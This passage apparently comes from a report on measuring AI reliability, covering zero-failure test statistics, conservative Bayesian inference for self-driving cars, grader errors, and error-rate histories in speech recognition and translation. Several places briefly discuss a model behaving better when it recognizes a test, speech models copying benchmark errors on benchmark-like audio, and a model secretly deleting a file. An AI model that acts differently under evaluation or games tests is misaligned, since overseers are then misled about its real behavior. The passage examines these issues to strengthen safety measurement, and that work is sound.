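### What a clean record predicts

A user may care less about an upper bound on the failure rate than about whether the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution and updates the distribution as evidence arrives.

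Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose that the observer starts with no reason to prefer any value of λ over another. A system with failure rate λ runs for t hours without failure with probability exp(−λt). After such a run, high rates have therefore become implausible, and the observer's updated distribution is t·exp(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−λs) for a known λ. Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

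chance of surviving s more hours = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion without failure.

The same formula works for outputs. Suppose a developer sees no failures in three million test outputs, then releases the model to users who request a billion outputs a day. The developer should expect only a 0.3% chance of a first day without a failure, even though the test results indicate a failure rate below one in a million.

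Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test with no failures. In one of their examples, the observer already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added about four percentage points.

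Treating every failure rate as equally likely is one of several ways statisticians express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that these methods can give conflicting answers when the data contain no failures. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on low rates and gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.9/n instead of 3/n. The paper recommends using all available knowledge candidly rather than choosing deliberately pessimistic figures, which can cause errors in later calculations. Suppose n outputs contained none of 100 different harms. A cautious analyst who assigns each harm a rate of 3/n gets a total of 300/n, although the same outputs show that all the harms together occur at a rate of at most about 3/n.

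### Life tests and test drives

Butler and Finelli also calculated the length of a life test, in which engineers run copies of a finished system and wait for failures. Their target was again a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
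| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is too little evidence for a confident estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies, by the rule of three. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

Systems that make decisions less often than flight software can be tested much faster. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input an hour would take about 32 years to test to the same standard on one machine, and a system with one input a day would take 16 months. An AI system that makes one critical decision a day is therefore far easier to verify than one that acts continuously.

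The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by this rate shows that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

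A real fleet would eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% and to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. The last row of the table assumes that they really are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The times in parentheses are for 100 cars.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
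|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Measuring or comparing rates takes 30 to 40 times as much driving as the simplest test, because either task requires about 100 failures and the simplest test requires none. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. If the cars were only 5% safer, showing it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations use a human death rate that is fixed and exactly known. The actual rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

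By the same formula, a developer would need about 124 million outputs to show that a new language model misbehaves 20% less often than an old one with a known rate of one in a million. That is about 40 times as many as the developer would need, under the rule of three, to show only that the rate is below one in a million. Developers who make many small improvements may therefore be unable to confirm any one of them, even if their combined effect would be easy to detect.

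### What prior knowledge can contribute

Road tests are rarely the only evidence of a vehicle's safety, since engineers may also have run simulations or proved that an emergency system works. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use such knowledge without exaggerating it.

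An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates before the test. Few engineers can justify that much detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, invented details can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues ask engineers only for their confidence θ that the true rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and for a tiny lower limit on the rate, set by events such as a tire failing on a highway. Infinitely many priors fit this information, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

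If the test produces no failures, this worst case allows only two possible rates. With probability θ, the car just meets its goal ε. With probability 1 − θ, it is very slightly worse than the rate p that the engineers hope to claim, which makes it the unsafe car most likely to pass. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is

θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

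n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the death rate of human drivers and the goal ε is a hundred times lower. With a strong prior (θ = 90%), the cars need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a weak prior (θ = 10%), they need 476 million. The formula gives about 273 million at θ = 50%, almost the same as the RAND figure, and zero at θ = 95%, because the engineers would already have the confidence they wanted.

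A strong prior reduces the amount of testing needed but does not slow its growth as the claimed failure rate falls. If the goal stays at a hundredth of the claimed rate, each tenfold reduction in that rate still takes ten times as many miles. If the goal stays fixed, the required miles increase faster. With θ at 90%, supporting a claim that the rate is ten times lower than that of human drivers takes about 760 million miles, 11 times as many as supporting a claim that it matches theirs. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most twice the goal takes about 6.9 billion miles.

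No amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the goal, ε. The prior specifies the probability that the rate is at or below ε, but not how far below. The worst case therefore puts all of that probability at exactly ε, and a test with no failures cannot shift any of it lower. To claim a lower rate, the engineers need independent reasons to believe in one before they start testing.

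Conservative Bayesian inference also becomes very demanding once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 deaths. Showing that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers requires about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with conservative Bayesian inference, even with the strong prior.

The argument then depends on whether 90% confidence is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues think that confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a system need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods. For an AI agent, a comparable safeguard might be a fixed limit outside the model that prevents it from transferring money or deleting files. But such a limit covers only the actions it blocks, and it gives no reason to expect the model to be honest.

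A good track record might also justify a strong prior. If a development method has met its target in all of n earlier products, and the observer began with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. But testing must have shown that each earlier product met the target, which takes about 27 billion clean miles per product if the goal is to be a hundred times better than human drivers. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Zhao and colleagues say the problem of justifying strong enough priors is unsolved.

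Another approach is to design the larger system so that its safety doesn't depend on a failure rate too low to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear power that did not let designers assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Designers who needed a lower probability had to add separate protection.

### When test results do not carry over

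These calculations all assume that the tests are independent random draws from real use and that the system stays the same afterward. Tests of language models often violate each assumption.

Suppose a model produces three million clean outputs in a test that includes no long conversations in another language. If such conversations make up 1% of its real use, the test provides no evidence about that 1%. The overall failure rate could be as high as one in 100, even though the rule of three appears to put it below one in a million. The share of real use missing from the tests therefore limits what they can prove. A similar gap arises if a model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, because none of the test outputs then represent its ordinary behavior.

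*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes the operational profile in its reliability estimate. It divides use into domains such as law and coding, and those into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for related ones, and each subdomain is weighted by its share of real use. The method starts from a range of plausible priors and reports the resulting range of estimates. It can also estimate the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, which is closer to what users need than a benchmark score.

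Even when the results are weighted correctly, a small sample from one type of use leaves the overall failure rate uncertain. If that type makes up a fraction w of real use and its n tests are all clean, it could still contribute as much as about 3w/n to the overall rate. For example, if medical questions make up a tenth of real use and 3,000 medical test prompts produce no failures, medical questions alone could still cause up to about one failure in every 10,000 outputs.

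Correlated trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Running 1,000 prompts 20 times each produces 20,000 outputs but tests only 1,000 situations. If the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is r, the standard correction divides the number of outputs by 1 + 19r. With r = 0.5, the 20,000 outputs carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe earlier work by Miller at Anthropic that adjusts standard errors for such clusters. But when there are no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which looks like certainty, so testers still need an upper bound on the failure rate, such as 3/n.

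Running the same prompt repeatedly helps a developer identify which prompts cause unsafe responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and treated the majority verdict as the prompt's true safety label. A single run matched that label 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. To estimate an overall failure rate, however, a tester usually learns more by spending the same money on new prompts.

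The steps within an agent's task are even less likely to be independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session, and they say that long conversations and agents need a different model. Whole tasks are more likely to be independent than steps, but a tester who counts tasks may get only 1,000 trials from a million steps.

An update can weaken the evidence from earlier testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to a car that receives new software after driving 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more,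 far more than the old version needed.

The last figure looks paradoxical, but it arises because the old version started with 90% prior confidence that it met its own goal, while the new version has only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one. A developer could instead justify a fresh prior for the new version, if the evidence allows. The example also suggests that developers could reduce testing by making small updates with well-understood effects, which preserve much more of the old evidence than training a new model does.

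### Errors by the grader

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their work after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had shifted to whether testers could trust the test equipment and the oracle, which judges the results. For language models, the oracle is the grader, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the model's failures.

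Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 outputs, and its grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, the grader flags one real failure and about 100 clean outputs. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.101%, about 100 times the true rate. If the developer cuts the true rate to a tenth, the measured rate falls only to 0.1001%, a change too small to notice.

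Subtracting the expected false alarms rarely solves the problem. The developer would have to know the grader's false-alarm rate very precisely, since an error of 0.001 percentage points is as large as the model's entire failure rate. Even if the developer knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms would still vary by chance. For the real failures to equal three standard deviations of this variation, the test needs about 9f/p² outputs, where f is the false-alarm rate. That is 90 million outputs in this example, compared with the 300,000 clean outputs needed to rule out the same failure rate with a perfect grader. Because p is squared, each additional nine takes a hundred times as many outputs instead of ten times as many.

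A second review of the flagged outputs works much better. If a second grader also has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, it wrongly confirms only about one in 1,000 of the first grader's false alarms. That leaves one false alarm for every ten real failures. The second grader sees only 101 of the 100,000 outputs, so having a human review them at $1 each adds about $100 to the $100 bill for automated grading.

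This gain depends on the graders making independent mistakes. If half of the first grader's false alarms are borderline outputs that the second would also misjudge, 50 false alarms remain for each real failure, and further reviews of the same kind barely help. Two graders built from the same model, or two people following the same ambiguous instructions, may well share mistakes. In that case, defining misbehavior more clearly may help more than adding a third reviewer.

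Reviewing flagged outputs also cannot recover failures that the first grader missed. If two graders make independent errors and each catches 90% of real failures, a test that counts an output as a failure only when both flag it finds 81% of them. The developer can instead send an output to a final reviewer when either grader flags it. The first stage then catches 99% of failures but produces about twice as many false alarms to review.

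If a grader misses 20% of failures at random, the developer needs only 25% more test outputs to support the same claim. Systematic misses are much worse, because if the grader never recognizes a certain kind of deception, that deception could be occurring at any rate, no matter how many outputs pass. To look for such blind spots, the developer has to have careful reviewers check a random sample of the outputs that no grader flagged. Ruling out missed failures at a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviews, which cost $300,000 at $1 each.

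## Error rates in speech recognition and machine translation

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured the error rate of speech recognizers on the same kind of telephone call. Many teams have worked on this one error rate, and they have replaced the underlying methods more than once. Machine translation has a shorter and less uniform record, but it adds data on how long people take to correct a machine's mistakes.

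The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript treated as correct. Ten errors against a 200-word reference give a rate of 5%. Every error counts equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate as much as leaving out "uh".

### Switchboard from 1995 to 2021

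Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic. According to *Learning string edit distance*, recognizers in the summer of 1996 had a word error rate above 45% on these calls, and below 5% on speech read aloud. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reviewed the results up to their own record of 8.0%. Microsoft and IBM set the later records. The table also covers CallHome, a harder collection of calls between friends and relatives. All rates from 2000 onward, except the 2004 figure, are for a single test set from 2000.

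| Date | System | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM (other test recordings) | 43% | |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | |
| 2004 | IBM (other test recordings) | 15.2% | |
| Early 2010s | Deep neural networks, several groups | 12–14% | 19–26% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
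| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

From 43% to 4.3% is a tenfold cut, so this test gained one nine in 26 years. The pace varied greatly.

| Period | Word error rate on Switchboard | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | about 4 |
| 2000–2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 12 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 3.5 |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 15 |

The slow stretch probably began after 2004. IBM's 2004 result of 15.2% comes from a harder set of calls than the 2000 test set. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that the same neural network had a word error rate of 8.0% on the 2000 set and 11.0% on the 2004 set. Scaling IBM's 15.2% by that ratio gives about 11% on the 2000 set, better than most of the deep networks of the early 2010s. On this rough conversion, recognizers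 kept improving at nearly the pace of the 1990s until 2004, then hardly improved for a decade.

Progress sped up again after 2011, when researchers showed that deep neural networks model speech sounds far better than the older statistical methods. But the first networks only matched or modestly beat the best older systems, with much less engineering, and the steep fall in error rates came from years of additions. In IBM's 2015 system, better language models, which estimate how plausible a sequence of words is, cut the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system in which the best individual network reached 6.6%, and combining it with others brought the rate to 5.8%.

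Experts at the time overestimated how much training data they would need to halve the error rate again. Saon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that machines could match the human error rate, which they put at about 4%, within a decade. They thought this would most likely take several orders of magnitude more training data. IBM reached 4.3% six years later with about the same amount of data, 2,000 hours of recordings.

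### Human transcribers as the yardstick

Many researchers had cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft traced the figure to a "personal communication" and decided to measure the rate themselves. Microsoft sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and the team added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One professional transcribed each call and another corrected the result. The corrected transcripts had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The team therefore announced that it had reached human parity.

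IBM disputed the claim five months later. It had three people transcribe the same calls, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech, and a fourth check their work. The lowest human error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that human parity was within reach on Switchboard and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

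The two estimates of human error on CallHome differ by 4.5 percentage points, which is more than IBM's systems improved on it between 2015 and 2017. Most of the difference comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out, most often "I". Professionals who work fast skip words that carry little meaning, so the human error rate depends on how much care the client pays for. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), from the same Microsoft group, calls the human rate a moving target. Another version of the Microsoft paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, more modestly describes the 5.9% as the error rate of "commercial bulk transcription".

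The machines also had an advantage they would not have with new callers, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported a 4.3% error rate in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* and gave this overlap as one reason their system had beaten the human figure. They added that they had tuned some of the system's settings on the test calls, and that IBM might have overestimated the human error rate.

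In a second check of the human transcripts, IBM's fourth transcriber listened to all the Switchboard audio again but removed only 4% to 9% of the errors. Either the remaining words were very hard to hear, or many of the "errors" were mistakes in the reference transcript.

### Errors in the reference transcripts

In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility. They hired a professional linguist to audit the Switchboard reference transcripts against the audio, with four independent human transcriptions for comparison. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a script had expanded every contraction in the reference, changing "I'm" to "I am", for example. The team then rescored IBM's 2021 system and several commercial ones, changing one part of the scoring at a time.

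| Scoring | IBM's 2021 research system | Microsoft's commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% |
| Later official lists of equivalent spellings | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Corrected transcripts | 2.72% | 6.08% |
| Revised rules for contractions, hesitations, "uh-huh" and timing | 2.30% | 4.50% |

Corrected transcripts alone removed 38% of the IBM system's apparent errors. They lowered the error rates of all six systems in the study by similar amounts, between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points, although the rates ranged from about 4% to 12% beforehand. The similar reductions suggest a floor in the measurement, a roughly fixed amount of error added to every system's score. The last step is more debatable, because it partly works by no longer counting some difficult words.

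This floor exaggerated the slowdown after 2017. Subtracting two percentage points from both 5.1% and 4.3% shortens the time per halving from 15 years to about nine. Results on CallHome, where error rates were further from any floor, also support this. Between March 2017 and May 2021, IBM's error rate fell by 34% on CallHome, compared with 22% on Switchboard.

Even a perfect audit would leave some uncertainty. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective truth beyond what human transcribers hear, and that unfamiliar accents can make transcription harder. If two careful listeners transcribe a mumbled word differently, any system's output will disagree with at least one of them.

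Faria and colleagues also examined the alternatives that a recognizer considers before choosing a transcript. A baseline system had a word error rate of 5.94%. With a few changes, and a perfect judge to choose among its candidates for each phrase, the rate would have been 0.18%. That is not a practical target, because the judge was given the correct answer and some phrases had thousands of candidates. Still, the system had usually generated the right words, and most of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate. A better checker may therefore reduce such errors more than a better generator would.

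Faulty references can also make systems look better than they are. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied VoxPopuli, a widely used test made from speeches in the European Parliament. They flagged the reference transcripts as wrong where four speech models unanimously disagreed with them, which affected about 3% of the words. Human annotators had corrected 93% of the flagged places in the same way. The six models with the lowest word error rates, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of these mistakes, writing words the speaker had not said or leaving out words the speaker had. No model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10% of them. Copying the mistakes lowers the leading models' error rates by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, which is a large part of their advantage.

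Whether the models copied the errors depended on how the audio sounded. Many transcribed the same sentences faithfully when a generic synthetic voice read them, and several did so when the researchers added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the original recording. Training had taught these models to treat audio that resembles the benchmark differently from other audio. Lebryk and colleagues estimate that any model scoring below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing errors.

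### Speech recognition in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems on more varied material, including meetings, audiobooks, podcasts and talks. It reports that in March 2026 the best average word error rate on short English recordings was 5.42%, and the tenth-best model's was 6.05%. On longer recordings, such as earnings calls and interviews, the best average was 7.32%. The difference in material means these averages are not comparable with the Switchboard figures, but they show that several errors per hundred words are still normal.

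Average error rates don't show how much systems differ when conditions change. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictated English messages to eleven systems in October and November 2026. One speaker read all the messages, some in a quiet room, some with a fan running and some in a whisper. The table gives five of the results.

| System | Quiet room | Fan running | Whispered |
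|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with automatic clean-up | 3.9% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Zoom Scribe | 7.4% | 3.6% | 34.7% |
| Whisper, run by the researchers | 8.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR, run by the researchers | 13.6% | 7.0% | 46.6% |

The messages differed between conditions, so the figures can be used to compare systems but not conditions. The reader also switched among American, South Asian, British and Irish accents, often within a message, so the study cannot isolate the effect of an accent. But it clearly shows that a normal test can reveal little about unusual use. Zoom's and OpenAI's systems were practically tied in the quiet room, but when the reader whispered, Zoom's left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's left out 1%. A larger test with 107 speakers confirmed that some systems lose many whispered words while others lose almost none.

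Some of the worst failures came from software around the model. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a filter that discards audio it classifies as silence, and the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Improving the model's average accuracy does not recover speech that the filter discards. Language settings had similar effects. When the researchers selected only English and played recordings that contained English and another language, three systems lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of cases.

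Word error rate is also a poor guide to the mistakes that matter most to a particular user. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings containing details that software needs to be exact, such as file paths, commands and identification codes. A system's word error rate only weakly predicted how many of these it got right. The best system recovered 91.8% of them, and the highest share of recordings with every detail correct was 68.7%. With about five details per recording, a 91.8% chance of getting each one right gives about a 65% chance of getting them all right, which is close to the observed 68.7%.

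Inventing content is a more serious failure than mishearing a word, and the mix of errors can reveal it. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, tested systems on speech that mixes English and Yoruba. In the more faithful systems, 69% to 73% of errors were wrong words, as one would expect from mishearing. In the two worst models, both language models that accept audio, added words made up 46% and 65% of the errors. Two systems with equal word error rates could therefore differ greatly in how often they invent content. The type of model matters because a system that generates fluent text can produce words that the audio doesn't support.

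### Machine translation

A sentence can have many correct translations, which makes translation errors harder to count. For two decades researchers relied mainly on BLEU, a score that compares a translation with a human reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the translation that also appear in the reference, lowered if the translation is too short.

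BLEU therefore measures similarity, and 100 minus the score is not an error rate. Suppose the reference is "The patient must not take this drug." The translation "The patient must take this drug" reverses the meaning, but all six of its words and four of its five word pairs match. "This medicine is forbidden for the patient" is correct, but only three of its seven words and one of its six word pairs match. Halving the distance to a perfect BLEU score thus does not correspond to any fixed reduction in errors.

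Expert annotation comes closer to a real error count. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators mark each faulty passage, classify the error (for example, as a mistranslation or a grammatical error), and rate its severity. The score is a weighted sum in which a major error counts more than a minor one, often five times as much. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker because annotators mark faulty passages and their severity without classifying the errors. They then give the whole text a score out of 100. Either method could yield a rate of major errors per thousand words, but published rankings usually combine everything into one score.

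The largest continuous record comes from the translation company Translated, whose *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* reports how many seconds per word professional translators take to check and correct machine output. The company collected over two billion edits from 136,000 freelancers and found that this time had fallen nearly linearly since 2014. In 2022, it predicted that editing time would reach one second per word within several years. A professional takes about one second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

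Press coverage put the 2015 level at about 3.5 seconds per word, or 2.5 seconds above the one-second target. Translated hypothesizes that each step takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that the line stays straight because resources have grown exponentially too. It cites computing power that doubles every two years and algorithms that became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2019. Over seven years, these trends together multiply effective computing power by about 500. The company has not measured the resources each step took.

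The series also has limits as evidence about errors. Translated sells translation, makes one of the translation engines in the data, and chose which edits to include. It left out sentences that needed no correction, so the series does not reflect the growing share of perfect output. It also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, which removes some of the worst failures, so the series could decline steadily while the rate of disastrous translations stayed the same. The company had expected sudden drops when new kinds of models arrived but saw none, perhaps because translators switched to each new engine at different times.

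Translated's figures on human review are more directly useful for estimating costs. Its machine translations contained about 50 errors per thousand words in 2022. One professional review removed 80% of them, leaving about 10, and a second removed only half of the rest, leaving about 5, even though the second reviewer read just as many words. If every later review also removed half, going from 5 errors to 0.5 would take three or four more reviews. It may take more than that, because errors that one expert misses are probably harder for the next to notice.

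Academic evaluations have a different problem because their tests became too easy. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluated 60 systems in 2025, including 24 language models and popular online services that nobody had submitted. Its report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Easy passages no longer separated the systems well, so the organizers developed a way to select difficult ones and used whole documents with more complex language. The harder test makes the ranking more informative, but its results can't be compared directly with those of earlier years, because a system could improve and still make more errors on the new test.

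### How much data a tenfold cut takes

Experiments that vary only the amount of training data measure the effort needed to reduce errors more clearly than years per halving, which measure only time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for several tasks on increasingly large subsets of the same datasets, choosing the best network size for each subset. On every task, the error followed a power law in the amount of data. The table uses their exponents to show how much more data is needed to reduce errors.

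| Task and error | Exponent | Data to halve errors | Data for a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: right label not in the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times | 110 times |
| Images: top guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times | 1,700 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| Translation: wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times | 65 million times |

The translation exponent is a projection and the least certain of the four. Hestness and colleagues used 4.5 million sentence pairs, and cutting the error rate tenfold from that point would take about 290 trillion pairs, or some 35,000 for every person alive. Under this relation, gaining another nine of reliability would require changing the method instead of collecting more data.

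The two image rows come from the same networks and the same pictures. A network whose first guess is wrong may have confused two breeds of dog, but if the right label isn't among its top five guesses, it has usually made a worse mistake. These worse mistakes became rarer much faster as the data grew. The amount of data needed to reduce an average error rate can therefore be a bad estimate of the amount needed to reduce severe errors, and in this case it is too high. Severe errors may not fall faster than average errors on other tasks.

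In these experiments, better network designs lowered the whole curve by a constant factor but did not change the exponents. That would explain why error rates on Switchboard fell quickly after each new idea and then returned to the same slow decline. A better method can still replace a lot of data. By 2021, Tüske and colleagues reached a 5.0% error rate with 300 hours of recordings, while the best systems of 2017 had needed 2,000 hours to do about as well.

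Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, partly because of mislabeled examples, though their main experiments had not reached that point. The flattening is visible on Switchboard, where Tüske and colleagues' error rate fell from 5.0% to 4.3% with 2,000 hours of data instead of 300. Taken at face value, these rates give an exponent of 0.08, and a tenfold cut would take about four trillion times as much data. If two points of each rate are errors in the references and scoring, a tenfold cut in the remaining errors would take 14 million times as much. Neither number is a usable forecast, but the nearly 300,000-fold difference between them shows how badly a small scoring error can distort estimates of the data needed for the next nine.

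Since 2017, developers have collected more speech than the old exponent implied they would need to cut errors tenfold. Hestness and colleagues had 11,940 hours, so they would have needed about 26 million; Lebryk and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3's speech models used 40 million. No common test shows whether errors fell as predicted. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, the larger Qwen3 model has an average error rate of 5.76%, slightly worse than some models trained on far less data. Those models are among the ones that reproduce the mistakes in VoxPopuli's references, so the comparison may make them look more accurate than they are. Much of Qwen3's audio also has only approximate transcripts, so an hour of it probably teaches a model less than an hour of carefully transcribed speech.

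The amount of data is also no longer a good measure of total effort. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) found that error in vision and language tasks depends jointly on the amount of data and model size, so increasing only one eventually stops helping. Many current translation systems are general language models trained mostly on ordinary text in many languages, with translated sentence pairs as a small part of the mix, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the effort that went into building them.

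### How far these records apply to misbehavior

The most serious limit on the comparison is the narrow range of error rates it covers. Switchboard's word error rate fell tenfold in 26 years, and correcting the reference transcripts lowers it further by less than half. At the same pace, going from 4.3% to one error in a million words would take another 120 years. This is not a forecast, because the record has no data on how speech recognizers behave between one error in 50 words and one in a million. Developers of language models already work at lower failure rates than any on the Switchboard curve, so the curve cannot be used to estimate the cost of their next tenfold reduction.

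Some speech recognition errors are also unavoidable because the words are unclear, and training cannot recover a sound that the microphone did not pick up. In much misbehavior, by contrast, the model has the information it needs to behave well. A model that secretly deletes a file, for example, can usually tell that the user would object. The error floors in speech recognition are therefore weak evidence that misbehavior has a floor at a similar level. However, misbehavior is harder to prevent in another way, because many people try to provoke it, while people rarely phrase a sentence to make a transcription system fail.

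The results on benchmark copying carry over more directly. Speech developers optimized for a public test, and their models learned to behave differently on audio that sounded like it, without the models intending to deceive. Training a language model against a fixed set of misbehavior tests could likewise lower the measured failure rate but change little in ordinary use. Lebryk and colleagues detected the problem by collecting fresh recordings from the same source as the test. Test cases that the developer has never trained on would serve the same purpose for misbehavior, but someone would have to write and grade a new set for each round.

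Finally, speech companies had limited reason to cut errors another tenfold. In Faria and colleagues' comparison, commercial recognizers cost between 3 and 7 cents per minute, while the two most accurate human services cost $1.25 and $2.75. The best commercial recognizer had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for those human services. Customers who could accept that error rate had no need to pay for a lower one. Developers often worked on other improvements instead. Srivastav and colleagues found that NVIDIA's models became less accurate in English when the company extended them to more languages. The slow progress after 2017 therefore partly reflects what companies chose to improve. A company that could lose its customers over one severe failure would have much more reason to keep reducing errors.

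## Self-driving cars: disengagements and crashes

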